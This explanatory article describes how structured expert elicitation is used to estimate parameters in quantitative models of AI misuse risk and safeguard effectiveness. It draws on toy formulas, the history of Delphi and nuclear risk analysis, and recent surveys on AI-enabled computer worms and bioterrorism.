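# Expert elicitation of parameters in quantitative models of AI safeguard effectiveness

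## What is being estimated and why experts are asked

Expert elicitation is a structured method for asking specialists about a quantity that nobody can measure directly and turning their judgement into numbers with stated uncertainty. Nuclear engineers and volcanologists have used it for decades. More recently, researchers have begun using it to estimate how much harm people might do with an AI model's help and how much of that harm a safeguard would prevent. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from helping someone do serious harm. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse), and check who users are before giving them access to sensitive capabilities.

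Classifiers use computing time, and a filter strict enough to stop an attacker will probably also turn away some biologists with ordinary questions. Whether a safeguard justifies these drawbacks depends on how much risk it removes, which a blocking rate in a test does not measure. For example, a filter that turns away 80% of would-be attackers saves few lives if nearly all of those attackers would have failed even with the model's help.

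### A toy model of annual harm

A small formula separates the things a decision maker would have to know:

Annual harm = N × [b × s1 + (1 − b) × s0] × H

Each input is a parameter of the model. The values below are invented, picked for easy arithmetic, and describe no real threat.

| Parameter | Symbol | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | N | 20 |
| Bypass probability: the chance that someone trying to misuse the model gets the harmful help despite the safeguard | b | 0.2 |
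| Probability that an attempt succeeds with AI help | s1 | 0.005 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds without AI help | s0 | 0.001 |
| Harm given success | H | 10,000 deaths |

The bracket is the average chance that one attempt succeeds. A fraction b of attempts get the model's help and succeed with probability s1, while the rest go ahead without it and succeed with probability s0. Without a safeguard, every attempt gets help, so b = 1 and the expected harm is 20 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. With the safeguard, b = 0.2 and the average chance of success falls to 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0018, which gives 360 expected deaths a year. If AI gave no help at all, there would still be 200, a baseline risk that no safeguard on an AI model can reduce. The safeguard therefore prevents 640 expected deaths a year, which is 64% of the total and 80% of the 800 added by AI assistance.

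The ratio s1/s0, here 5, is the uplift, the factor by which AI help raises an attacker's chance of success. If it were 2 and everything else stayed the same, expected deaths would be 400 without the safeguard and 240 with it. The same filter would then prevent 160 expected deaths, a quarter of the earlier figure. Doubling N would double the benefit. Testing the filter on its own cannot determine either the uplift or N.

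The formula is crude because it assumes, for instance, that the number of attempts stays the same however easy attacks become. But its basic structure is standard. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written at the organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also calculate risk as the frequency of triggering events, times the probability that the whole sequence of events is completed, times the resulting harm. They also estimate a baseline without AI first, to work out what AI adds.

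### Why incident records and capability tests do not supply the numbers

The record of past attacks involving AI misuse offers little data for estimating such values. Murray and colleagues judged at the end of 2025 that reports of AI-related incidents were too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and that old incidents may not be informative about new models. They make a partial exception for biological attacks, whose absence in recent years at least puts an upper bound on that risk.

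For rare catastrophes, waiting for more data would not help much either. If the toy numbers were exactly right and the attempts were independent, a decade with no successful attack would have a probability of about 37% without the safeguard and about 70% with it. That result would favour the view that the safeguard works by odds of less than two to one, and by then the developer would have replaced both the model and the safeguard several times.

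Tests of AI models are far more plentiful, but they measure something else. The leading AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, and Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only the source of a risk. A model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) doesn't show who would attack, whom they would target or how the harm would come about. In the toy model, a benchmark score bears only indirectly on s1. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help out of a model, bears on b, at least for attackers who resemble the testers. An uplift study, which compares people's performance on a task with and without AI, comes closest to measuring s1/s0, but for a study task rather than an attack. Such studies are also expensive, and newer models soon replace the ones they cover. None of these tests measures N or H.

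This leaves human judgement. Xing and Morrow (2024) write in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that analysts often need such judgement when data are sparse or do not apply, when uncertainty is great, or when the problem is too complex to model accurately. Catastrophic misuse of AI arguably meets all of these conditions.

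### What an expert's answer looks like

Even someone who knew all five values in the table exactly could not predict how many people would die next year. Without the safeguard, the 20 attempts produce on average 0.1 successful attacks a year. About nine years in ten would pass with no deaths, and the average of 1,000 deaths a year would come from the occasional year with 10,000 or more. This chance variation is called aleatory uncertainty, and studying the parameters more closely does not reduce it. The expert's uncertainty about s1 is epistemic. For a given model and group of attackers, s1 has a fixed value that the expert does not know, and better evidence would narrow the possibilities. Elicitation mostly concerns epistemic uncertainty.

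The two are easy to confuse in a question about H. One attack might kill nobody and another a hundred thousand people, yet an expert could be fairly sure that the average is near 10,000. The range for the next attack therefore differs from the range for the average. Murray and colleagues ask for the range around the average, and concede that this probably understates the total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

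Asking experts to estimate a fixed quantity also assumes that the quantity exists. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), written for the European Food Safety Authority, requires assessors to define every quantity so that someone could determine its true value, at least in principle. "How dangerous is this model?" does not meet this requirement, but "In what fraction of misuse attempts during the year after release will the model give usable help?" comes much closer, once "attempt" and "usable" are defined.

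An expert then answers with a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 100% over the values the quantity might have. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University explains in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that these probabilities are subjective, meaning that each is one person's degree of belief given all the evidence that person has. The beliefs must still obey the laws of probability, and they should converge on the observed frequency where plenty of data exist on identical repeated events.

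Few people can draw such a curve on request, so the interviewer collects points on it. Morgan gives the example of a colleague who has often driven to the airport. Asked for the longest the drive could take in normal traffic, the colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a drive of 60 minutes and raises the maximum to 65. He estimates that the shortest drive would take between 25 and 30 minutes, and that there is a 98% chance of arriving in under 60 minutes and a 65% chance of needing more than 40. A few more questions like these define the curve well enough to use. The colleague's first maximum was 20 minutes below his final one, which shows why the procedure needs an interviewer.

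Two common summaries of the curve are its median and its 90% range. The expert thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below the median. The 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the expert sees a 5% chance that the truth is below it and a 5% chance that it is above. If an expert gives the bypass probability a median of 0.2 and a 90% range of 0.05 to 0.5, and the other toy values stay fixed, then expected deaths with the safeguard in place have a median of 360 and a 90% range of 240 to 600.

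Expected harm, however, depends on the mean, which can differ from the median. An expert might be 90% sure that b is 0.1 but see a 10% chance that someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguard for everybody, which would make b equal to 1. Her median is 0.1 and her mean is 0.19. The formula gives 280 deaths a year with the median and 352 with the mean. A modeller who records only "best guess: 0.1" leaves out the 10% chance, which is the part of her opinion that matters most to the estimate.

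### From Delphi to AI risk models

Delphi, the first formal method, began with a military question. At RAND, a US research organisation, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, and further questionnaires narrowed them to between 167 and 360. The report stayed secret for ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then described the method, in which experts fill in a series of questionnaires and receive controlled feedback on the group's opinions between rounds. Khodyakov (2023) lists it as the first journal article on Delphi.

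The disagreement had narrowed from a hundredfold to roughly twofold, with estimates between 167 and 360, but nobody found out whether the true value lay in that range. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that opinions converged markedly over the rounds in most of RAND's exercises, but convergence only sometimes indicates accuracy. RAND later published *Delphi Assessment*, in which Sackman (1974) concluded that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had shown its principles and methods to be scientifically tenable.

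Meanwhile, nuclear regulators had to argue that reactor meltdowns were sufficiently improbable, even though meltdowns were too rare to count. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor safety. Critics attacked it heavily, and the commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. Later studies still estimated probabilities but followed stricter procedures. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes how one of them, NUREG-1150, responded to earlier criticism by adopting explicit principles for choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them against known biases and documenting everything. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) extended the practice to radioactive waste. Outside the nuclear field, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list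 uses of structured elicitation in public health, civil aviation and earthquake resistance. They also list the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where it supported decisions from 1995 to 2018.

These methods were applied to AI later than to other fields. In 2025, the SaferAI team adopted the nuclear industry's combination of event sequences and expert judgement, along with the IDEA protocol, a descendant of Delphi in which experts make private estimates before and after a discussion. The team built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and has since begun to extend the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Also in 2025, other groups published estimates for AI-enabled bioterrorism and computer worms.

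### The argument over putting numbers on it

The standard objection to using elicited numbers is that it makes guesses look more authoritative than they are. A figure such as 360 deaths a year looks like a measurement, and a reader who sees it in a summary table can't tell that most of its inputs were experts' judgments. Experts often share this concern. *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that some are reluctant to give numbers partly because they think that even a number for their own uncertainty conveys more precision than the evidence warrants.

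Morgan, who has run many elicitations, warns that people who know a subject well cannot always predict it well. He thinks this doubt should grow as questions move from natural science towards matters that depend on individual and social behaviour. The toy model contains both kinds of question. A microbiologist may have real insight into how often an untrained person would fail at a laboratory task, but how many people will try to cause a mass-casualty attack next year depends on human intentions, and it is not obvious that anyone is an expert on that. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) also compared 16 sets of guidelines for eliciting expert judgement and found little empirical evidence behind almost any of the choices of method.

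The standard reply is that people who refuse to write down a number still use one implicitly. RAND's *Outline of a Study for the Plans Analysis Section*, a Cold War planning document, argues that any analysis bearing on the choice between weapons already contains crude judgements of how likely various wars are, and that stating those judgements makes it possible to improve them. Similarly, a company that releases a model with one safeguard and declines to build a stricter one has acted on some belief about how much risk remains.

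Using words instead of numbers is no safer. Morgan reports that when members of a scientific committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency attached probabilities to the word "likely", the lowest probability the word could cover differed between members by four orders of magnitude. A disagreement that large about s1 would outweigh everything else in the toy model, and a committee that agreed on the word "unlikely" might never notice it. Regulators also cannot check a word like "rarely" against a numerical limit, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

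In a test, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He disputed all three. For one step, they had raised the most likely value from 50% to 85%, and he proposed 60%. The test involved only one reviewer, and they had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. Still, he could dispute the estimates only because the scenario stated them as numbers.

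The complaint that "we don't know the probabilities" is about whether experts' answers are any use. Some defenders of elicitation dismiss it. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on sea-level rise, argues that a subjective probability only quantifies someone's uncertainty, so there is nothing there not to know. That is true, but it guarantees only that an expert can always give an answer.

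The better reply is that estimates can be corrected, but its strength depends on the evidence available for correcting them. WASH-1400 is an encouraging example. Its probabilities were disputed from the start, but it identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to accident risk, and the Three Mile Island accident four years later developed through events of that kind. For AI misuse, the prospects for correction vary by parameter. Testers can attack a safeguard and revise b within weeks, and controlled trials can check parts of the uplift. For N, and for H in a type of attack that has never happened, there is little to compare an expert's estimate with except other experts' estimates.

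## Dividing the risk into quantities that experts can estimate

The toy model has five parameters, but a researcher could skip the formula and ask experts directly how many people will die. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* took roughly this approach. It asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that likelihood. Other researchers ask experts about the parts of a risk and multiply the estimates themselves.

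An expert who estimates the total risk directly can consider everything they think is relevant, but nobody else can see what they considered. If experts estimate each part separately, others can see where they disagree and which estimate new evidence should change. The total then depends on the modeller's formula, so it omits any factor the modeller left out.

### Making two experts answer the same question

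Dividing a risk helps only if experts understand each part the same way. Suppose a researcher asks, "How likely is an attacker to get past the safeguard?" One expert might picture a teenager trying for an evening on a public chatbot, while another pictures a state agency that can work on the problem for a year. They might answer 5% and 95% even if they agree on how likely each attacker is to succeed.

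A usable question specifies the actor, the period, the kind of access to the model and the threshold for success or harm. With these details added, the earlier question about bypass probability might read: "Of the individual professional hackers who try to misuse this model through its public interface in the year after release, each with at most $10,000 to spend, what fraction will get help that a panel of specialists would judge sufficient for the task?" The wording is clumsy, but if two experts give different answers, they probably disagree about the fraction and are not just reading the question differently.

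Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, sorted actors into five classes by resources, from a hobbyist with a few days and $1,000 to a state that can put 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into one operation. They told respondents to assume that the AI model had no safeguards and that anyone could download and modify it. They twice tested their wording on a few experts and forecasters and revised it.

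They still had trouble with the time period, first asking what actors could and would do within three months, then changing this to twelve months because they wanted an annual risk. Multiplying the three-month answers by four would not have given correct annual figures. An event with a 10% chance in every quarter has a 34% chance over the year, not 40%. Estimates of what actors could do have no general conversion, because a hacker who cannot do a job in three months might manage it in twelve or never.

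The threshold of harm matters just as much. An expert can think a $1 billion attack fairly likely and a $10 billion attack very unlikely, so their answer to a question about "a major attack" depends on which size they have in mind.

### GovAI's model of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data as they spread by themselves from computer to computer. The best-known examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, which they estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. They argue that the main obstacle to such an attack is writing an "elite exploit", their term for code that takes control of widely used software remotely, with high privileges and without the victim doing anything.

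The survey used a baseline in which AI improves no further. It compared this with a scenario in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work.

The researchers invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 8 cybersecurity experts responded, though 2 of the experts completed only a shorter version. In the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters responded again but only 4 experts did. The experts were people who were easy to reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the report. Everyone received a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates. Respondents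 could not discuss their answers with each other and then revise them.

For each class of actor, the model multiplies two probabilities. Capability is the probability that an actor in the class could launch a data-damaging worm within the year. Willingness is the probability that at least one actor in the class would launch one if able. If p is capability × willingness, then

Probability of an attack = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)(1 − p5)

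The product of the bracketed terms is the probability that none of the five classes attacks. The expected loss is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. The formula covers only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might prompt defenders to improve their security or encourage imitators, and either would change the probability of a second.

The following table shows the baseline medians from the second wave alongside the researchers' own estimates. Each cell gives the figures for the researchers, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

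| Class of actor | Willing to attack | Able to develop an elite exploit | Able to do the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| Individual professional | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
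| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

With the researchers' medians, the formula gives a rough annual probability of a major attack of about 4%, compared with 38% for the experts' medians and 26% for the superforecasters'. This calculation ignores the spread around the medians. There have been two such attacks since 2009, a historical rate of around 13% a year.

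Almost all of the ninefold gap between the researchers and the experts comes from willingness. If the experts had kept their own views on capability but used the researchers' willingness figures, their 38% would have fallen to about 3%. This supports dividing the risk, because a direct question would have revealed the gap but not its source. There is less reason to trust the numbers themselves, because willingness, like the number of attempts in the toy model, depends on human intentions, and each expert median here is based on four people.

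The closer agreement on capability is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Halstead and Righetti adjusted their own estimates to roughly match the survey where they found the evidence ambiguous. One example is their estimate of the ability of mid-level teams to develop elite exploits.

### Two weak points in the worm model

Respondents gave the probability that a randomly selected member of a class could develop an elite exploit. The researchers then assumed that all members of a class are equally capable, which turns the answer into the probability that every member can do it. This makes a large difference for individual professionals, of whom there were 10,000 to 100,000 by the survey's estimate. If 0.1% is the fraction with the skill, 10 to 100 people already have it, but if it is the chance that every member has it, probably nobody does.

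Market prices support the second reading. Elite exploits sell for millions of dollars, and Halstead and Righetti point out that prices would collapse if individual hackers could produce them. But a respondent could have meant either, and the AI scenario is clearly about a fraction, since 25% of these hackers would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. The researchers now think a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better, because willingness also depends on that number.

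The other weak point is the damages parameter, which the researchers set themselves. They reasoned that it depends more on economics than on knowledge of cybersecurity, so their respondents had no special insight into it. That is fair, but the survey therefore did not test the parameter, and the evidence for it is thin. Two of their calculations put the damage from NotPetya at $2.6 billion and about $17 billion. For a future attack, they give a range of $1 billion to $150 billion when they describe the risk model's results, $10 billion to $150 billion after reviewing past attacks, and $10 billion to $100 billion when they convert direct answers into losses. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about $12 billion, $39 billion and $32 billion. Switching from one range to another can roughly triple the typical loss even if the respondents' answers stay the same.

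In the model, the AI scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. Within each group of estimators, the 90% range for expected damage spans one to two orders of magnitude. A safeguard that halved the risk would shift such a range by only 15% to 30% of its width on a logarithmic scale.

### The same risk, asked about directly

In the first wave, the researchers also asked about the total risk in two ways. In one question, they asked how likely at least one data-damaging worm was to cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. In the AI scenario, the experts' median rose 3.5-fold to 41% and the superforecasters' threefold to 15%, which implies baselines of about 12% and 5%.

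The model's figures also cover major attacks that cause less than $10 billion in damage, so they are not directly comparable. If damages follow a lognormal distribution with a 90% range of $1 billion to $150 billion, a little over half of attacks exceed $10 billion. The medians in the table would then imply about 21% for the experts and 14% for the superforecasters, two to three times their direct answers. This difference is small compared with the width of the ranges, and some of it may arise because the answers come from different waves, as half of the experts had dropped out by the second.

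The other direct question produced a larger discrepancy. Respondents divided their probability among ranges of total annual damage, such as $100 million to $1 billion. The researchers multiplied each range's probability by its damage, added the results and let respondents correct the sum. The table compares the resulting baselines with those the researchers derived from the question about a $10 billion attack.

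| Baseline expected damage per year | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from the probability of a $10 billion attack | $2.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| From the bins, after respondents' corrections | about $15 billion | about $10 billion |

Past attacks suggest a figure on the order of $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti call the estimates from the bins implausible and give them less weight. The bins count every attack in the year rather than only the first, but the researchers doubt that smaller attacks could account for the difference, since the largest worms should do most of the harm.

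The top bin may partly explain why the estimates were so far above the historical rate. The median expert gave a probability of 0.095% to damages between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. These answers may have been meant as "almost certainly not", but they add between $1 billion and $10 billion to expected annual damage, which is as much as the historical average or several times more. Few people have a feeling for the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%, and here that difference determines the result. Respondents had the chance to correct the total, but the median corrected figures were still far above the historical rate.

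The same people's answers to the two questions differed by a factor of six to ten on the size of the risk, but by much less on how much AI would raise it. In the binned answers, expected damage rose between the two scenarios from about $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster, or by factors of about 4.5 and 3.3. The corresponding factors from the question about a $10 billion attack were 3.5 and 3.

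The ratio could still be wrong despite that consistency, because everyone had read the same briefing, which argued that elite exploits are the bottleneck, and nobody can check a forecast about a scenario that did not occur. In the first wave, the median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's capability in 2032, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2030. After Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the researchers judged such forecasts conservative. They do not think the capability has arrived, since nobody has publicly released a version of it without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would qualify.

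### The survey's question about safeguards

The worm model has no bypass probability, so the researchers asked about the effect of safeguards in a separate question in the first wave. Respondents assumed that AI had reached the capability in the scenario. For each of two policies, they estimated the risk of a worm causing more than $10 billion of damage, relative to the risk under open release without safeguards.

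Under one policy, companies keep their models proprietary and train them to refuse harmful requests. The description specifies that five testers working full time for a week fail to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safety measures on many topics, but that ten testers working for two months find at least one. Companies aim to fix any new universal jailbreak within two weeks. Under the other policy, selected software companies and vetted security researchers get the unrestricted model for the first four months, while the public gets a version with the safeguards just described. After that, anyone can download the model without safeguards.

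The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that both policies would reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. They generally thought refusals would mainly stop individuals, while better-equipped groups would get past the refusals or steal the model. Several doubted that four months would be enough for defenders, who have many flaws to fix. Some argued that releasing the model openly afterwards would cancel the benefit.

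These estimates probably overstate the effect of a single company's safeguard, so a developer can't apply them directly to its own. The proprietary policy applies to all companies with similar models, and its description stipulates that no openly available model is meaningfully better than the best one of August 2024. Respondents were therefore considering a world in which attackers have few alternatives. In practice, an attacker whom one company turns away may go to another company or download a weaker model.

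The precise description of the testing doesn't give the bypass probability, b, either. Five testers working for a week put in 5 person-weeks of effort, and ten testers working for two months put in more than 80. To estimate b from this, a respondent must guess how many attackers would do that much work and how many could use a technique that somebody else had published. Each respondent made these guesses privately, along with guesses about theft and about how much refusals would hamper defenders, so two people who gave the same relative risk may have disagreed on all of them.

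### Where other models put the safeguard

Righetti's earlier *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) models a different threat, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. The model has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

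Righetti bases the AI scenario on results that a study could produce: in a controlled trial, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make influenza viruses, and an expert panel rates attack plans made with AI help as satisfactory. He estimates that in this scenario the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, and the median rises from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. The uncertainty is at least as large as in the worm study, with Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario running from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year.

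Righetti labels these six parameters "pre-mitigation", and none of them is the chance of getting past an AI model's safeguards. He does conclude that mitigations could lower the risk significantly. The inputs to SaferAI's nine cyber models come from a more elaborate elicitation procedure, but these models also leave out that chance because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI.

| Model | Main parameters | Treatment of AI safeguards |
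|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | Number of actors, attempts per actor, success at each step of the attack, damage | No term; attackers have full access |
| Halstead and Righetti on worms | Capability, willingness, damages | A separate question about relative risk |
| Righetti on bioterrorism | People, laboratory ability, chance of being stopped, attempts, chance of an epidemic, deaths | No bypass term among the six parameters |

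The omission makes sense for these researchers' question, because a company deciding whether a capability is dangerous should first ask what would happen without safeguards. But the results describe the harm that safeguards could prevent, so a reader who takes them as forecasts for a model with safeguards will overestimate the risk.

Righetti estimates that about 1% of people with a science or engineering degree could make a virus in a laboratory without further AI help, and about 11% could in the AI scenario. Suppose a modeller adds the missing term, the share of these people who get past the safeguard, and sets it at 20% for illustration. The average would then be 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 1% = 3%, so the safeguard would have removed 8 of the 10 percentage points that AI added. This calculation assumes that people who get past the safeguard are no better in the laboratory than those who don't.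 If persistence and technical skill go together, the safeguard mostly stops people who would have failed anyway and removes less than 8 points. A modeller who adds a bypass term therefore has to ask experts about different kinds of attackers separately, or ask how persistence and skill are related.

### Do the parts give better answers than the whole?

Some critics of detailed risk models would rather show experts everything known about an AI system and ask them to estimate the expected damage. Their best argument is that the formulas leave out how criminals, companies and governments react. If a type of attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will take it up. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. A product of fixed numbers doesn't include these reactions, but an expert who estimates the total can allow for them. Omitting one could change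 the result more than any refinement of the parameters.

They also distrust consensus on narrow questions. If experts agree about every part of a model but would give very different totals, they disagree about the formula. A modeller who publishes only the calculated total hides that disagreement and relies on a structure that most of the experts might reject. This is less of a problem in nuclear engineering, because engineers know a good deal about how the failure of one component leads to the failure of another, while nobody knows the structure of a future wave of cyberattacks nearly as well.

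Defenders of detailed models reply that a broad question leaves each expert to build a model in their head. If one expert allows for better defences and another forgets them, their answers will differ and nobody will see why. Narrow questions make it easier to get everyone to consider the same scenario. Critics could answer that varied scenarios are useful, because averaging the experts' answers also averages over assumptions that a single modeller might get wrong. That may be true of a large and varied group, but a panel of four or eight will not cover many scenarios.

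The experimental evidence doesn't settle whether dividing a question into parts makes estimates more accurate. Halstead and Righetti cite studies in which it did in some cases. They also cite work in forecasting and econometrics in which simple models generally matched or beat complex ones, especially when data were sparse. These findings are compatible if a few well-chosen parts help and many parts do not, and Halstead and Righetti use this reasoning to justify a model with only three kinds of parameter. Experiments on accuracy also need questions with known answers, such as the length of a river. The annual damage from a kind of attack that has happened only twice isn't known, so how far the experimental results apply to such risks is a guess.

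Dividing a risk into parts should help when the combined error from the parts is smaller than the error in a direct estimate of the total. Suppose an expert's estimate of each part is typically wrong by a factor of 3. With three parts and independent errors, some errors cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 7. That is an improvement if the expert's direct estimate would have been wrong by a factor of 10. But if all three errors are in the same direction, as they might be for someone who is generally alarmed about AI, the product is wrong by a factor of 27. Errors in the same direction matter more when there are more parts. With ten parts, each wrong by a factor of only 2, the product is wrong by a factor of about 9 if the errors are independent and about 1,000 if they are all in the same direction.

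Keeping at least the bypass probability separate also makes a safeguard model easier to update. When red-teamers report new results, the developer can replace that one number and recalculate. An expert who gave only a total would have to work out in their head how much the new results should change it, and may not remember what bypass probability the earlier answer assumed. Asking experts for the total directly is still a useful check. If their answer differs from the model's result by a factor of ten, either the formula omits something the experts know about or the experts have misjudged a very small probability, and the researchers can ask them which.

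## Asking how the risk would change if a safeguard were in place

An expert who can estimate a total risk can also answer conditional questions, where they estimate a probability assuming that a stated condition holds. Comparing the same expert's estimates with and without a safeguard seems to give the safeguard's effect without a formula or a bypass probability, although the estimates depend heavily on what the wording of the questions leads the expert to picture.

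### Writing the question

The question should state what AI can do, what the safeguard is, who adopts it, when, and which outcome counts. An invented example for cyberattacks might read: "Assume that by 31 March 2027 an AI model has matched the best of five teams of security specialists on a named test. Assume also that from 1 July 2027 every company offering a model this capable screens all requests with a classifier that ten paid testers failed to get past in two months. What is the probability that a single criminal attack using AI causes more than $10 billion of damage during 2028?"

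The companion question has to state that no company screens requests. If it doesn't mention screening, experts will rely on their own forecasts of what companies will do. An expert who expects nearly all companies to screen requests will give almost the same risk estimate for both questions, however well she thinks screening works.

The starting date matters because a classifier switched on in July 2027 can't stop someone who got the model's help in May and attacks the following year. An expert who notices this will estimate a smaller reduction in risk than one who assumes the classifier was always in place.

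Small changes to the capability condition can also shift the date it is met by a year or more. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the first AI model to beat the median virologist on the test, with each virologist answering questions in their own specialties, came out in February 2024. OpenAI's o3 later beat 94% of them. "AI outperforms virologists" could describe either result, so in a survey that used the phrase, some experts would be answering about the past and others about the future.

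### The Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, present the survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters mentioned earlier. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. The specialists included heads of molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Each participant estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, both unconditionally and under thirteen scenarios about what AI could do.

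| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory screening by companies that make DNA to order | 0.4% |

Some other capabilities raised the experts' median by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave much the same answers to the capability questions as the experts did. The researchers also asked about a milder scenario in which AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus. The two measures together again brought the estimate back close to the baseline. Righetti's six-parameter model also gave an annual risk of about 1% for its AI scenario, but he helped write both studies, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

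In the 50% scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the two measures together remove 0.85 of those points, or 89%. An AI company can't claim that reduction for its own safeguards, because the 0.4% estimate is also conditional on a DNA synthesis screening law. An expert could have given the same answer while believing that each measure independently removes two-thirds of the added risk, or that the law alone removes 89% and the model safeguard does nothing.

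It is also unclear what the AI half of the package contains. In one part of its memo on the study, the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as companies implementing measures against jailbreaking. Elsewhere in the memo, it adds a requirement that frontier models be proprietary, which means that developers don't release the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This is a large addition, because people who can download a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. If the experts assumed that every frontier model was proprietary, a company can't bring the risk down to 0.4% by protecting only its own models.

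The screening condition requires major economies to make DNA companies check their customers and orders. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a coalition of scientists, technologists and former White House officials was still calling for compulsory screening in June 2026. The 0.4% is therefore best read as an estimate for a proposed policy.

The 1.25% figure is also harder to interpret than it looks. As the memo describes the question, it assumed the capability but did not specify whether safeguards would be in place. An expert who thought companies and governments would probably respond to the capability would already have included some of the safeguards' benefit in their estimate, so the gap between 1.25% and 0.4% would understate the measures' full effect.

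### A condition that came true early

By April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, o3 had matched the top team of virologists. Williams and colleagues report that the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. TIME concluded that human-caused pandemics might be five times more likely than a year before.

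The experts' answers give some support to this conclusion. Suppose one expert held all the median views. Her baseline of 0.3% has to be an average over futures in which AI matches the virologists in time and futures in which it doesn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. She could give a match a probability of at most 20%, because at that probability her 1.5% risk given a match already contributes 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%, even if the risk without a match is zero. Her baseline therefore mostly reflects futures in which AI doesn't match the virologists in time, and those are now ruled out. If she has learned nothing else, her estimate should now be 1.5%.

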